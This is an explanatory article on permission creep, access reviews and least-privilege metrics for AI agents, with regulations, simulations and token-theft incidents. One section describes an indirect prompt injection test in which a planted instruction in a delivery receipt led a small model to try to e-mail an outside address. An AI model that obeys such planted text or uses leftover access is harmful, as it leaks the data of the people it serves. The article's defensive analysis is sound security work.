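# Permission creep and periodic access reviews for AI agents

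## What entitlements, permission creep and access reviews are

Permission creep is the build-up of access rights that an identity in a computer system keeps after it no longer needs them for its work. The identity may be the account of an employee, a program or, more recently, an AI agent. Organisations mostly deal with the problem through periodic access reviews, also called recertification, in which a responsible person, usually a line manager or the owner of an application, confirms or revokes existing rights. In practice these reviews remove few rights. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the rights they reviewed, while the ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of rights were excessive.

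### AI agents as holders of access

For the purposes of access control, an AI agent is a language model with tools. The model receives a task and writes a tool call, which is the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model chooses the next call. The model picks the calls, but what they can reach depends on how the organisation has set up the credentials that the software presents to other systems (such as an API key or a token), the roles attached to the account behind those credentials, and the list of connected tools.

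A call succeeds only if a tool supports the operation and the account has the right to perform it. An agent whose only tool looks up one ticket by its number cannot delete tickets, even if its account could. If the same agent has a general tool that runs any database query, only the account's rights limit what it can do. A prompt instruction to leave billing data alone makes calls involving that data less likely but does not block them.

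Some agents use the credentials of the employee who starts them and so inherit that person's rights. Others have a service account (an account that belongs to a program). For example, a company might give a customer-support agent its own service account, which on the first day can only read support tickets. The agent then has one entitlement, which is a right held by an identity to perform an operation (read) on a resource (the ticket store). The single right is called a permission. An identity can hold an entitlement directly or through a role, which is a named bundle of permissions that administrators assign as a whole.

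Some months later the company wants the agent to issue refunds. The administrator adds the service account to the role that second-line support staff have, since that role includes refunds. The role also includes the rights to change a customer's e-mail address and to export the contact list, which nobody wanted the agent to have. After a year the agent holds ten entitlements. It needs the six that let it read tickets, reply to them, read orders, customer records and help articles, and issue refunds. The other four are the e-mail and export rights, read access to a folder of contracts from a trial that ended in the spring, and write access to an old ticket system that the company has replaced but never switched off.

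Only the access to the contracts folder and the old ticket system is permission creep in the strict sense, because the agent once needed it. The e-mail and export rights were excessive from the day the administrator granted them. A review should catch all four, and they count equally toward the excess share, which is the fraction of granted entitlements that the holder should not have.

All ten are also standing access, which doesn't expire and stays usable between tasks until someone removes it. The agent can issue refunds, for example, even when no ticket is open. Anyone who steals the agent's credentials can use all ten rights, and anyone who plants misleading text in a ticket can try to steer the model into using them. The principle of least privilege is meant to limit this exposure. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards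 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as allowing users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access that their assigned tasks require. Under that principle, the support agent would have six entitlements.

### How a review runs

The details differ between companies, but the *Access Review Procedure* in software company GitLab's online handbook gives a fair idea of the steps.

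A review starts with deciding which systems it covers. GitLab ranks its systems in tiers, and its Security Compliance team reviews the Tier 1 and Tier 2 systems that fall under a compliance or regulatory programme. Tier 3 systems are out of scope, although GitLab encourages their owners to check at least once a year for accounts of people who have left. If the support agent's company followed the same rule and kept its contracts folder on a Tier 3 system, reviewers would never see the agent's entitlement to that folder.

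Someone then exports the list of accounts and permissions from each system. GitLab looks for the account name, user name, e-mail address, level of access, creation date and date of last access, as far as the system can supply them. An auditor will want to know that the list is complete, so the person who runs the export keeps the query, a screenshot showing the date and time, and where possible a row count or a hash of the file. The support agent's row from the customer database would probably show a last access this morning. That date covers the whole account, so it would not show that the agent has never changed an e-mail address.

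Next, the rows are assigned to reviewers. At GitLab these are system owners, managers or both, depending on how many people use the system. They have ten business days to complete the review. The review tool sends them a reminder five days before the deadline, and a chat message follows three days before. Two days before, the reminder also goes to the reviewer's manager and the security compliance manager. On the due date, the matter goes to the chief information security officer.

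Reviewing the access of people who have left is almost mechanical. GitLab compares each access list with the current staff in its personnel system and opens a removal request for any account without a match. Reviewing current staff is harder because the reviewer has to know which roles and departments should have access to the system. If the reviewer flags a user or cannot verify that the access is appropriate, the team checks with the user's manager within seven calendar days. GitLab removes the access if the manager agrees that it is unnecessary, or if the team and the manager cannot agree in time. If waiting seems too risky, GitLab revokes the access immediately and lets the user apply again. These checks only happen when someone questions an entitlement, so they don't catch access that a reviewer approves without thinking.

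The Security Compliance team cannot remove access itself, so it opens a request for each account and assigns it to the system owner or to IT Operations. Afterwards someone confirms the change and keeps proof of it, such as a screenshot or a new user list. Some removals also require what GitLab calls a lookback, a check on what the account did while it should not have had the access. The simplest lookback compares the last login with the date on which the access stopped being appropriate, and a later login leads to a full review of the account's activity. A person who has moved to another team may well have stopped logging in, but the support agent logs in all day. If it has leftover rights on a system it still works in, comparing dates would not show whether it had used them.

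Finally, the auditor sees the export with its proof of completeness, the decisions, the removal requests, the confirmations and any lookbacks. GitLab aims to finish within a month of the export so that the data do not go stale. It expects that a review would probably count as ineffective for compliance purposes if any part ran past the end of the quarter. GitLab reviews all users of Tier 1 and Tier 2 systems once a year, and privileged users of Tier 1 systems every quarter. It also does quarterly reviews of applications that matter for financial reporting under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and checks for departed staff every quarter on both tiers. An ordinary entitlement outside the financial applications can therefore go unreviewed for about a year.

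### Which rules require reviews

Baumer and colleagues list Sarbanes-Oxley, the Basel III banking rules, MaRisk (the German supervisory requirements for banks) and HIPAA (the US law on health data) among the sources of the duty to review access. The texts that spell out the duty differ in how often they call for a review and whose accounts they cover.

Under NIST's account management control, AC-2, organisations review accounts at an interval they choose, and NIST names service accounts as one type of account. An enhancement to the least-privilege control, AC-6(7), has organisations review the privileges of chosen roles or classes of users, confirm that the privileges are still needed, and reassign or remove those that are not. Besides periodic reviews, AC-2 requires that account managers be told, within a period the organisation sets, when an account is no longer required, when a user leaves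 or transfers, and when an individual's need to know changes. NIST's minor release of August 2025 did not list changes to either control.

PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review all user accounts, including those of vendors, at least once every six months. They must also review application and system accounts, at a frequency they choose based on a written risk analysis. In both cases they must address any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Both types of review have been mandatory since 31 March 2025.

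Neither requirement mentions AI agents. On a plain reading, an agent with its own service account falls under the flexible rule, while the access of an agent that borrows an employee's credentials is reviewed every six months with the rest of that employee's access. Two agents that do the same work could therefore be reviewed on different timetables. The PCI Security Standards Council wants user accounts reviewed because access can outlast a change in somebody's job, and system accounts because access can outlast a change in what the system does. The second reason is a rather good fit for an agent whose tasks keep expanding, even though system accounts have the looser timetable.

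Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 (European Union, 2024), part of the technical standards under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to update access rights when changes are necessary and at least once a year, or at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Although the requirement is to "update" rights, doing so seems to require reviewing them first, and the same article has firms assign responsibility for reviewing and revoking them. Firms must also withdraw access "without undue delay" once it is no longer necessary. Read strictly, this means that removing an unneeded entitlement cannot wait for the next review.

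None of these provisions sets a target for how much access a review should remove. A review can in principle satisfy an auditor even if managers confirm every entitlement, as long as the paperwork is complete and nobody notices the excess access. Whether a review did any good therefore has to be measured in a different way.

### The review problem in numbers

Baumer and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to formalise the access review problem, start from two facts about every pairing of an identity with a permission: whether the identity has the permission, and whether policy intends it to. That gives four counts. True positives (TP) are entitlements that the identity holds and should hold. False positives (FP) are the excessive ones. False negatives (FN) are permissions that the identity lacks but needs, and true negatives (TN) are permissions that it rightly lacks. The excess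 share, which they call the false discovery rate, is then

excess share = FP / (TP + FP)

A review removes some of the granted entitlements. It helps if the excess share falls and balanced accuracy does not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of needed permissions that the identity holds, TP / (TP + FN), and the share of unneeded permissions that it lacks, TN / (TN + FP). The second condition is meant to stop a reviewer from eliminating the excess by revoking everything. Baumer and colleagues count the problem as solved when the excess share reaches zero and balanced accuracy has not dropped.

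The support agent holds ten entitlements and needs six of them. Suppose the company's systems have 46 permissions in all, so there are 40 that the agent should not have. The table compares three possible reviews. The revocation rate is the fraction of the ten entitlements that the reviewer removes.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Revocation rate | Excess share | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
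| Before the review | 6 | 4 | 0 | 36 | – | 40% | 95.0% |
| Reviewer removes three excessive rights | 6 | 1 | 0 | 39 | 30% | 14% | 98.8% |
| Reviewer removes all four excessive rights and one needed right | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 50% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Reviewer removes three needed rights | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | 30% | 57% | 70.0% |

The reviewer who removes three excessive rights has the same revocation rate as the one who removes three needed rights, but the share of remaining rights that are excessive falls to 14% in the first case and rises to 57% in the second. A revocation rate alone therefore shows what share of rights a review removed but doesn't show whether those rights were excessive.

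The reviewer who removes all four excessive rights but also one needed right fails the test. With 40 unneeded permissions and six needed ones, each correct removal adds 1/80 to balanced accuracy and each wrong removal subtracts 1/12, so it takes almost seven correct removals to offset one wrong one, and the agent has only four excessive rights. This ratio equals the number of unneeded permissions divided by the number of needed ones, and it would be far higher in a company with thousands of permissions. The penalty seems too severe. Baumer and colleagues observe that a mistaken revocation may interrupt work briefly, whereas a mistaken confirmation leaves a security risk in place, yet their test can weigh the milder error much more heavily. The result also depends on how many permissions one chooses to count. The excess share avoids both problems, but it has to be read together with some count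 of needed rights lost.

Both measures assume that somebody knows which entitlements are excessive. An experimenter can invent a department and write down the right answers beforehand, but a real export doesn't include those answers, and the company is asking its reviewers to supply them. Records from real reviews can therefore yield a revocation rate directly, but calculating an excess share requires another source of truth, such as an expert's estimate or a log of what the account has used.

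## How agents accumulate rights: a formal model and simulations

The support agent went from one entitlement to ten in a year, and whoever granted the access had a reason each time. There are several ways an agent can gain rights it later does not need, and some leave access that is harder to find or remove.

### Routes to excess access

A new task may need a permission that earlier tasks did not. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses an attack that would have been prevented by a token limited to read access to a single repository (a store of program code). But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Whoever manages the token can add permissions task by task, which interrupts the work, or grant broad access at the start, which an attacker can misuse by planting an instruction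 for the agent. Either way, the token keeps the permissions it has been given unless somebody removes them.

Agents can keep the access they were given for a pilot project. *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an ITPro opinion piece by a manager at the identity-management vendor JumpCloud, describes a team that connects an agent through an existing service account or API key to prove the agent's value. The pilot goes into production and the original token stays active. By the time an auditor asks about it, the business may depend on the workflow, so removing access is risky.

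An agent that reuses a service account also gets whatever rights the account's earlier uses required. Suppose the company had given its support agent the account of a program that compiles sales reports every night. The agent could have read all sales records from its first day. Nobody could have removed that right without breaking the reports, and the account's logs would have mixed the activity of both programs.

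An agent that runs with an employee's credentials or copies its creator's permissions also inherits any permission creep that person has accumulated. An employee who moved from finance to customer support two years ago may still have access to the payroll system, and an agent they set up could have it too. ITPro adds that such an agent may stay active after its creator changes jobs again. The employee's new manager may not know it exists.

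Connecting a new tool widens an agent's reach even if the rights on its existing accounts stay the same. ITPro describes a demonstration in which security researchers manipulated GitHub Agentic Workflows into fetching information from private repositories and posting it in public comments. Reading a private repository and posting a comment can each be harmless alone, but Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that harm can come from a combination of authorised actions. Agents also tend to use the broader tools they are given. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. A log showing that such an agent used a broader right therefore doesn't establish that it needed that right.

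Finally, agents can accumulate saved approvals. Some agent software asks the user before it carries out a call and offers to remember the answer. A user who clicks "always allow" during one task also approves the same kind of call for later tasks. The click may not add to the account's rights, but it lets the agent use an existing right without asking. If the software stores the approval in its own settings, the approval would not appear in the list of accounts and permissions that a reviewer receives.

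Research has paid little attention to how permissions of this kind should end. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, and finds only 72 that deal with authority. It finds mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire with age. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed. None of these works measures how often each route occurs in practice, so it is unclear which route contributes most to the excess.

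### The support agent month by month

The support agent has its own service account, so it avoids inherited rights and reused accounts. The table shows how its four excessive rights came about over the first year, assuming each change takes effect at the start of the month.

| Month | What changes | Needed | Held | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The agent starts reading tickets | 1 | 1 | 0% |
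| March | It also replies to tickets, reads help articles and logs its replies in the old ticket system, which the company is phasing out | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| April | A trial begins in which it answers questions about contracts | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| May | The trial ends | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| August | It starts issuing refunds, for which it reads orders and customer records; the refund role adds the e-mail and export rights | 7 | 10 | 30% |
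| October | The company stops using the old ticket system | 6 | 10 | 40% |

The excess share rises in May, August and October. In August an administrator grants new access, but in May and October the agent's rights stay the same and its needs shrink. A careful check of each access request could have kept out the e-mail and export rights in August, but not the contracts folder or the old ticket system, because the agent needed both when it received them. The administrator can recognize those rights as excess only if somebody reports that the trial or the migration is over, or if somebody checks again later.

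### Measuring exposure over time

The excess share describes a single moment. In October it weights the contracts folder, which the agent has not needed since May, the same as the old ticket system, which the agent needed until September. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that also count how long unneeded access lasts. It uses "privilege creep" to mean that a capability remains reachable after the last step that justified it, which is permission creep within a single task.

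Their model treats a task as a workflow of T steps. Each permission combines a tool, an operation, a resource and a scope. At step t, three sets of permissions matter (the notation here is slightly simplified):

- Aₜ is everything the agent can reach just before it makes the call.
- Pₜ is the smallest set that the current step requires.
- Fₜ is the set that the current step or any later step requires.

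Capability-step exposure (CSE) adds up the permissions that the agent can reach but does not need at that step:

CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ ∖ Pₜ|

The sign ∖ means "without", and the vertical bars count the members of a set. Each unnecessary permission adds one unit to CSE for every step it stays reachable. CSE includes permissions that become reachable too early as well as those that stay reachable too long, so it is broader than creep.

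Stale-after-use exposure isolates the creep. If Hₜ is the set of permissions that earlier steps required, then

stale exposure = Σₜ |(Aₜ ∖ Fₜ) ∩ Hₜ|

The symbol ∩ denotes the intersection of two sets, meaning the elements that belong to both. A permission counts here if the agent can still reach it, an earlier step needed it, and no current or later step does. A permission that no step ever needs goes into a separate count called never-required exposure.

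Residual privilege debt is the number of permissions the agent can still reach after the workflow ends, |A| at step T + 1. The task requires no permissions at that point, so the count includes those that were necessary until the final step.

The same arithmetic works for the support agent if each month counts as a step. The agent has one unneeded right from May to July, three in August and September, and four from October to December, which gives a CSE of 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 permission-months. The contracts folder accounts for 8 of these and the old ticket system for 3, so stale exposure is 11. The remaining 10 come from the e-mail and export rights, which the agent never needed. If the company retired the agent on December 31 but forgot to disable its service account, the residual debt would be ten permissions, including the six that the agent had been using until then.

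Calculating the measures requires knowing exactly what each step needs and what the agent can reach. Yu and colleagues note that an agent may be able to reach more than it has been explicitly granted, through delegated credentials or cached sessions. Their simulator has no such indirect paths, but a company would have to reconstruct them from its active tokens and sessions.

### A three-step example

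Yu and colleagues illustrate the measures with a workflow in which an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Reading requires permission r, configuring requires c and messaging requires m. They compare three policies for granting these permissions.

Under Static Task Scope, the agent receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them. Under Monotonic On-Demand, the agent receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps it afterwards. Under Step Lease, the agent receives only the permission for the current step and loses it when the step ends. A lease is a grant that expires unless somebody renews it. The table lists the permissions the agent holds but doesn't need at each step.

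| Policy | Reading | Configuring | Messaging | CSE | Stale exposure | Residual debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Task Scope | c, m | r, m | r, c | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | none | r | r, c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Step Lease | none | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting on demand halves the total exposure, from six units to three. All of the reduction comes from the period before each permission's first use. For example, the agent cannot yet send a message while it is reading the object. The permission r becomes stale once the reading is done, and c becomes stale after the configuration change. Since neither Static Task Scope nor Monotonic On-Demand revokes permissions, both leave r open for two more steps and c for one. Stale exposure depends on how long the agent keeps a permission after its last use, regardless of when the agent received it.

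The support agent's company roughly followed Monotonic On-Demand, since it granted rights when a task called for them. Granting rights this way did not remove the agent's access to the contracts folder.

### The replay of 12 workflows

Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 workflows of four to seven steps, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth policy, Full Access, under which the agent can use every capability in the workflow's domain. For each workflow, a program replayed a fixed sequence of requests under each policy, once normally and once with an attack, for a total of 96 runs. No language model was involved. The table gives the averages for the normal runs. The exposure before first use follows from the other figures by subtraction.

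| Policy | CSE | Before first use | Stale after use | Never required | Residual debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26.00 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13.00 | 0 | 13.00 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that replaced Full Access with an exact list of the permissions each task needs could truthfully report that exposure had fallen by 78%, even though stale exposure had not changed. The list leaves out permissions that the task never needs, but those it no longer needs remain until they expire or are revoked. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend separating the components of exposure before crediting an improvement to revocation.

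In the attack runs, the program requested a capability that an earlier step had legitimately used but no remaining step needed. The capability was available in every run under the three policies that never revoke access, and in no run under Step Lease.

These results are weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice. Yu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, with one permission per step and no permission used twice. Under those rules, a workflow of T steps without revocation always produces T(T − 1)/2 units of stale exposure, because one more permission goes stale after every step except the last. Workflows of four, five, six and seven steps therefore produce 6, 10, 15 and 21 units, which average to the reported 13. The replay confirms that the software calculates the measures correctly, but the 13 follows from the design of the workflows. The 117.33 for Full Access also depends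 on how many capabilities the researchers put into each domain.

The 12 workflows are also tidier than real work, with no retries, alternative branches or returns to an earlier step. In practice, the support agent might read a ticket, look up an order and then read the ticket again to check a detail. Step Lease would withdraw its right to read tickets between the two readings and then grant it again, even though the right is not stale, because a later step still needs it.

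Step Lease scores zero because it takes the permission needed at each step from the same list that the researchers use to measure excess. Yu and colleagues call it an upper bound and do not propose it as a deployable system. A practical lease would have to infer what the agent needs, and a wrong guess could block the work or leave too much access open.

### An agent that follows a planted instruction

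In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues let Qwen2 7B, a small language model that Alibaba released in 2024, choose the calls in one simulated e-mail workflow. The model had to read a message, draft an answer, send the approved answer and archive the original. Under each of the four policies, they ran the workflow three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 24 episodes.

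In the 12 attack episodes, after the approved message had gone out, a delivery receipt arrived containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material that the agent reads. The task no longer required the right to send, so these episodes tested whether stale access would let the attack through.

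Qwen2 tried to send the second message in all 12 episodes. The message went out in all nine episodes under Full Access, Static Task Scope and Monotonic On-Demand. Step Lease blocked it in all three episodes, and the model then archived the original message as planned. The model completed the required sequence in all 24 episodes, so revoking the right to send did not prevent it from completing this particular task.

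The lease limited what the model could do after being fooled, but did not make it any better at recognising the attack. This protection also depends on timing, because every policy would have left the right to send available if a planted instruction had arrived while the agent still needed to send the approved answer. The software generally checks a capability's name but not its target, so this kind of lease could not be relied on to stop an attacker from redirecting the approved message.

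The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three repetitions under each policy produced the same sequence of actions and so amount to a single case. The test also used only one model, one workflow and one wording of the attack. A newer model might ignore the receipt and send no second message under any policy. The stale right would remain, though, and an attacker could still exploit it with an instruction that did fool the model or by stealing the model's credentials.

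The attacked episodes took longer with leases, averaging 41.9 seconds, compared with 29.5 to 34.4 seconds under the other policies. But Yu and colleagues did not randomise the order of the runs, and they warn that warm-up effects may have influenced the times. It is therefore unclear how much time leases add. Yu and colleagues also do not establish whether more stale exposure leads to more harm outside the simulator.

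### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025 a thief used standing access that hundreds of companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers could connect the agent to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, by granting Drift an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another without the user's password.

The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, months before the data theft, according to company findings quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens against Salesforce from 8 August to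 at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of data and searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed timeline of what the attacker did with its token. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and listed the types of data there one second later. Over the following days, the attacker counted records, studied how support cases worked and checked query limits. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Salesforce and Salesloft notified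 Cloudflare six days later. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but replaced them all.

Cloudflare's chatbot was still in service, so a manager who reviewed its standing grant in July would have had good reason to confirm it. A narrower grant might have limited the damage. The token gave access to the text of the whole support archive, which seems a lot for a tool that puts visitors in touch with the company. However, Cloudflare does not list the permissions the integration needed, so it is hard to tell how much of the access was excessive.

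The security company SpyCloud had a different problem, a grant that had outlived its use. In *Salesloft Drift Incident*, SpyCloud says it was "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift. But a token still connected Drift to its Salesforce account, and the incident exposed data about SpyCloud's relationships with its own customers. SpyCloud does not say how long the grant had outlived its use. A review could have helped here, because someone who compared the connected applications with the current suppliers would have had a reason to remove Drift.

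The attacker did not need to fool the chatbot or even talk to it. Any integration with the same tokens would have been equally useful, with or without a language model. The incident is therefore evidence about the danger of standing access, not about the behaviour of AI agents. Salesloft afterwards replaced its credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and restricted privileges to the minimum needed.

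Context AI's office suite had AI agents that could act in users' other applications. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder probably stole some users' OAuth tokens in March 2026 and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. At least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" for the suite's permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that can include passwords and keys. Neither company says whether the employee was still using the suite. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, so a reviewer who started from Vercel's list of suppliers would probably have missed the employee's grant of access.

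## How often reviews remove access: records and surveys

A review can also fail when the entitlement is on the list but the reviewer simply confirms it. Measuring how often that happens requires records of real decisions, which few companies publish. In 2024, Baumer and colleagues cited only four papers on access reviews, one of which is the source of the 1.2% revocation rate they quote.

### One quarterly campaign

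The rate comes from a large European organisation with more than 15,000 employees, which has to review access across the whole company to comply with regulations. *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (2021), by Sebastian Groll and three colleagues, describes one of its quarterly campaigns. Kern (2026), a co-author, reprints the paper in his dissertation. The company asked 855 reviewers to decide on 71,464 entitlements held by 10,891 employees, covering 1,623 different permissions in 13 application systems.

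| Outcome | Entitlements | Share of all | Share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% | – |

The paper reports that reviewers kept 93.9% of entitlements. They made no decision on most of the remaining 6.1%, leaving almost four entitlements undecided for every one they marked for removal. Groll and colleagues consider such gaps normal in a campaign of this size, since reviewers fall ill and technical problems occur. Even if the company had also removed every undecided entitlement, the revocation rate would have been only 6.1%.

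The average reviewer had 84 entitlements to decide on and marked one for removal. Each decision concerned one employee, so at most 887 employees, or 8% of those under review, could have lost an entitlement. The real number must be lower, because some employees lost several.

These figures count decisions, and some decisions to remove access may never be carried out. Martin, in *Importance of Recertification Completeness in the Control Environment*, warns that management can complete every other step of a review and still leave the unneeded accounts and entitlements in place. The 1.2% is therefore the most that the reviewers' decisions can have removed.

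### Looking for wrong approvals

Groll and colleagues wanted to identify mistaken approvals after a review. They worked with a vendor of access review software whose customers had asked how to tell whether reviewers were careful enough.

Groll and colleagues borrowed a method from crowd labelling, in which many people sort items such as pictures of galaxies into categories. These projects often have several people label the same picture and go with the majority. In an access review, usually only one person decides on each entitlement, so the researchers had to simulate the missing opinions.

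A separate machine-learning model was trained on each reviewer's decisions. The model used attributes of the employee and the permission, such as the employee's department and the application, to predict whether that reviewer would keep or remove the permission. All the other reviewers' models then voted on each approval, and the approval counted as suspicious if the vote went against it.

The first attempt failed because the models voted to keep almost everything. Most were trained on decisions that were nearly all approvals, and a few were trained on a single decision. Many also had to vote on matters their reviewer knew nothing about. For example, a model trained on decisions about marketing staff might have to vote on a software developer's access to an unfamiliar application.

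Groll and colleagues therefore gave each model an experience score, which rises with the number of attributes that its reviewer's past decisions share with the case at hand. They then calculated a quality score for each approval:

quality score = total experience of the models that vote to keep / total experience of all voting models

Suppose two models with an experience score of 0.9 vote to remove an entitlement, and four models with a score of 0.1 vote to keep it. In a simple count, 67% of the votes are for keeping it. When each vote is weighted by experience score, the quality score is 0.4 / 2.2, or 18%. If approvals below 60% are flagged as suspicious, this one is flagged only under the weighted vote.

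For the final test, Groll and colleagues applied that threshold to the decisions about one large application. Reviewers had kept 34,744 of its entitlements, marked 383 for removal and left 1,054 undecided. The method flagged 33 of the approvals. The researchers checked them with experts from the two companies and confirmed that 30 were wrong.

Four of the flagged approvals involved two employees who had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew they had left and marked the rest of their permissions for removal, but the system administrator responsible for these four did not know and approved them. Such delays are common. Security Magazine reported a survey from the Covid-19 pandemic in which half of organisations took three days or longer to revoke a departed worker's access. For other flagged approvals, the experts thought that reviewers had pressed the wrong button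 or decided too hastily.

At least some of the 887 removals, as in the example of the two leavers, concerned people who no longer worked there. A comparison with the personnel system would have caught these without a reviewer's judgement. The share of current employees' entitlements that reviewers removed was therefore probably lower than 1.2%.

Experts confirmed 30 of the 33 flags, so the method rarely raises a false alarm at this setting, but this result does not show how many wrong approvals it missed. Groll and colleagues chose a strict threshold so that the experts would have only a few cases to discuss, and the 33 flags amount to about 0.1% of the approvals. If the reviewers had revoked access in the 30 confirmed cases, the revocation rate for this application would have risen only from 1.06% to 1.14%. Checking a random sample of the unflagged approvals would have given a much better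 estimate of the total number of wrong approvals.

The method also has a limitation that a larger test would not remove. Its models learn from reviewers' decisions, so they can flag an approval that differs from what colleagues do, but not a mistake that every reviewer makes. If every manager in finance confirms an obsolete reporting right, the models will vote to keep it too.

### What a rate of 1.2% can mean

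*Rethinking User Access Certifications* (Schira, 2018) recommends that companies track the percentage of entitlements that each review removes. It notes that an unusually low percentage can reflect either extremely good controls, which leave little to remove, or reviewer fatigue, which may cause reviewers to miss most of what they should remove.

How well the reviewers did depends on the excess share before the review. If they removed no needed rights by mistake, then

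share of excessive rights caught = revocation rate / excess share

Kern gives a reason to think such mistakes are rare. Reviewers tend to accept existing rights when in doubt, so the rights they revoke are very likely to be excessive. The table applies the formula to a revocation rate of 1.2%. The first three excess shares are hypothetical, and the last is the average estimate of the experts Baumer and colleagues interviewed.

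| Excess share before the review | Share of excessive rights caught | Excess share after the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 24% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 8.9% |
| 22.8% | 5.3% | 21.9% |

The same record can come from a perfect review or from one that missed about 95% of the excess. In the last row, 228 of every 1,000 entitlements are excessive at the start. The reviewers remove 12 of them, which leaves 216 excessive entitlements among 988. If each quarterly review removed the same 1.2% of the remaining entitlements, a company would need 22 reviews, or five and a half years, to remove all the excess, assuming no new excess was added.

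The estimate of 22.8% is the average from ten specialists in Germany whom Baumer and colleagues found through personal and professional contacts. Six were consultants, one was an engineer, and three managed access inside companies (two insurers and a biotech firm). They had five to 19 years of experience. Their estimates varied a fair amount, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. But given that average and spread, even the lowest estimate must have been above 3%, more than twice the revocation rate.

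Baumer and colleagues compare this estimate with the 1.2%, but the two figures describe different populations. The experts estimated excess access in medium-sized and large organisations generally, which would include companies that seldom review access and systems that no review covers. The 1.2% comes from a quarterly campaign covering 13 of a single company's systems. Earlier campaigns may already have removed the obvious excess, leaving reviewers to check mainly what had built up over three months. Nobody measured the excess share at that company, so the last row of the table combines one company's decisions with an opinion about companies in general.

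Three of the 2021 paper's four authors and two of the 2024 paper's four had positions at Nexis, which sells software for access reviews. It is hard to see how this commercial interest could have distorted a count of decisions in a customer's records, but it could more easily have influenced the choice of experts, many of whom also make a living from improving access management.

Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, accepts parts of both explanations. He assumes that most existing entitlements are correct, so he expects a high keep rate. But he also says that reviewers get careless when they have many decisions to make, and that a manager may not understand what a permission allows. Approving access is also easier than revoking it, because revoking a right can slow down somebody's work. The 30 confirmed errors show that reviewers at the company did approve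 access wrongly, but they are far too few to establish that anywhere near a fifth of entitlements were excessive. If 22.8% of the entitlements in the tested application had been excessive, reviewers would have left nearly 7,900 of them in place.

Finding out which explanation is right takes a lot of work, even for a company that knows where to look. In another study that Kern describes, researchers analysed the history of access changes at a producer of pharmaceutical technology and found 1,157 role assignments that were unusual given the employee's attributes. The company's experts looked at a selection and thought it included likely cases of excess access. Checking all of the assignments would have taken too much effort, so they never established how many were excessive.

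The ambiguity matters when companies decide how often to hold reviews. Schira suggests considering less frequent reviews if they lead to few or insignificant changes. This makes sense for a company that removes access automatically when people change jobs, since its reviews will find little. But a company whose reviewers approve everything would also see few changes, and if it followed the same advice, it would leave excess access in place for longer. It would be safer to check a random sample of approvals thoroughly before reducing the frequency.

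### Higher figures from vendors

Some software vendors report much larger removals. SailPoint sells identity management software, and its *strengthening control over user access* describes a bank that had run its reviews with spreadsheets and e-mail before introducing the software for 30,000 users. SailPoint says the new system reduced risk by "removing 10% of inappropriate access". At another bank, with 25,000 users in the system and reviews of 29 financial applications, SailPoint says the change "eliminated 20% of unnecessary entitlements" and shortened the reviews from three months to four weeks.

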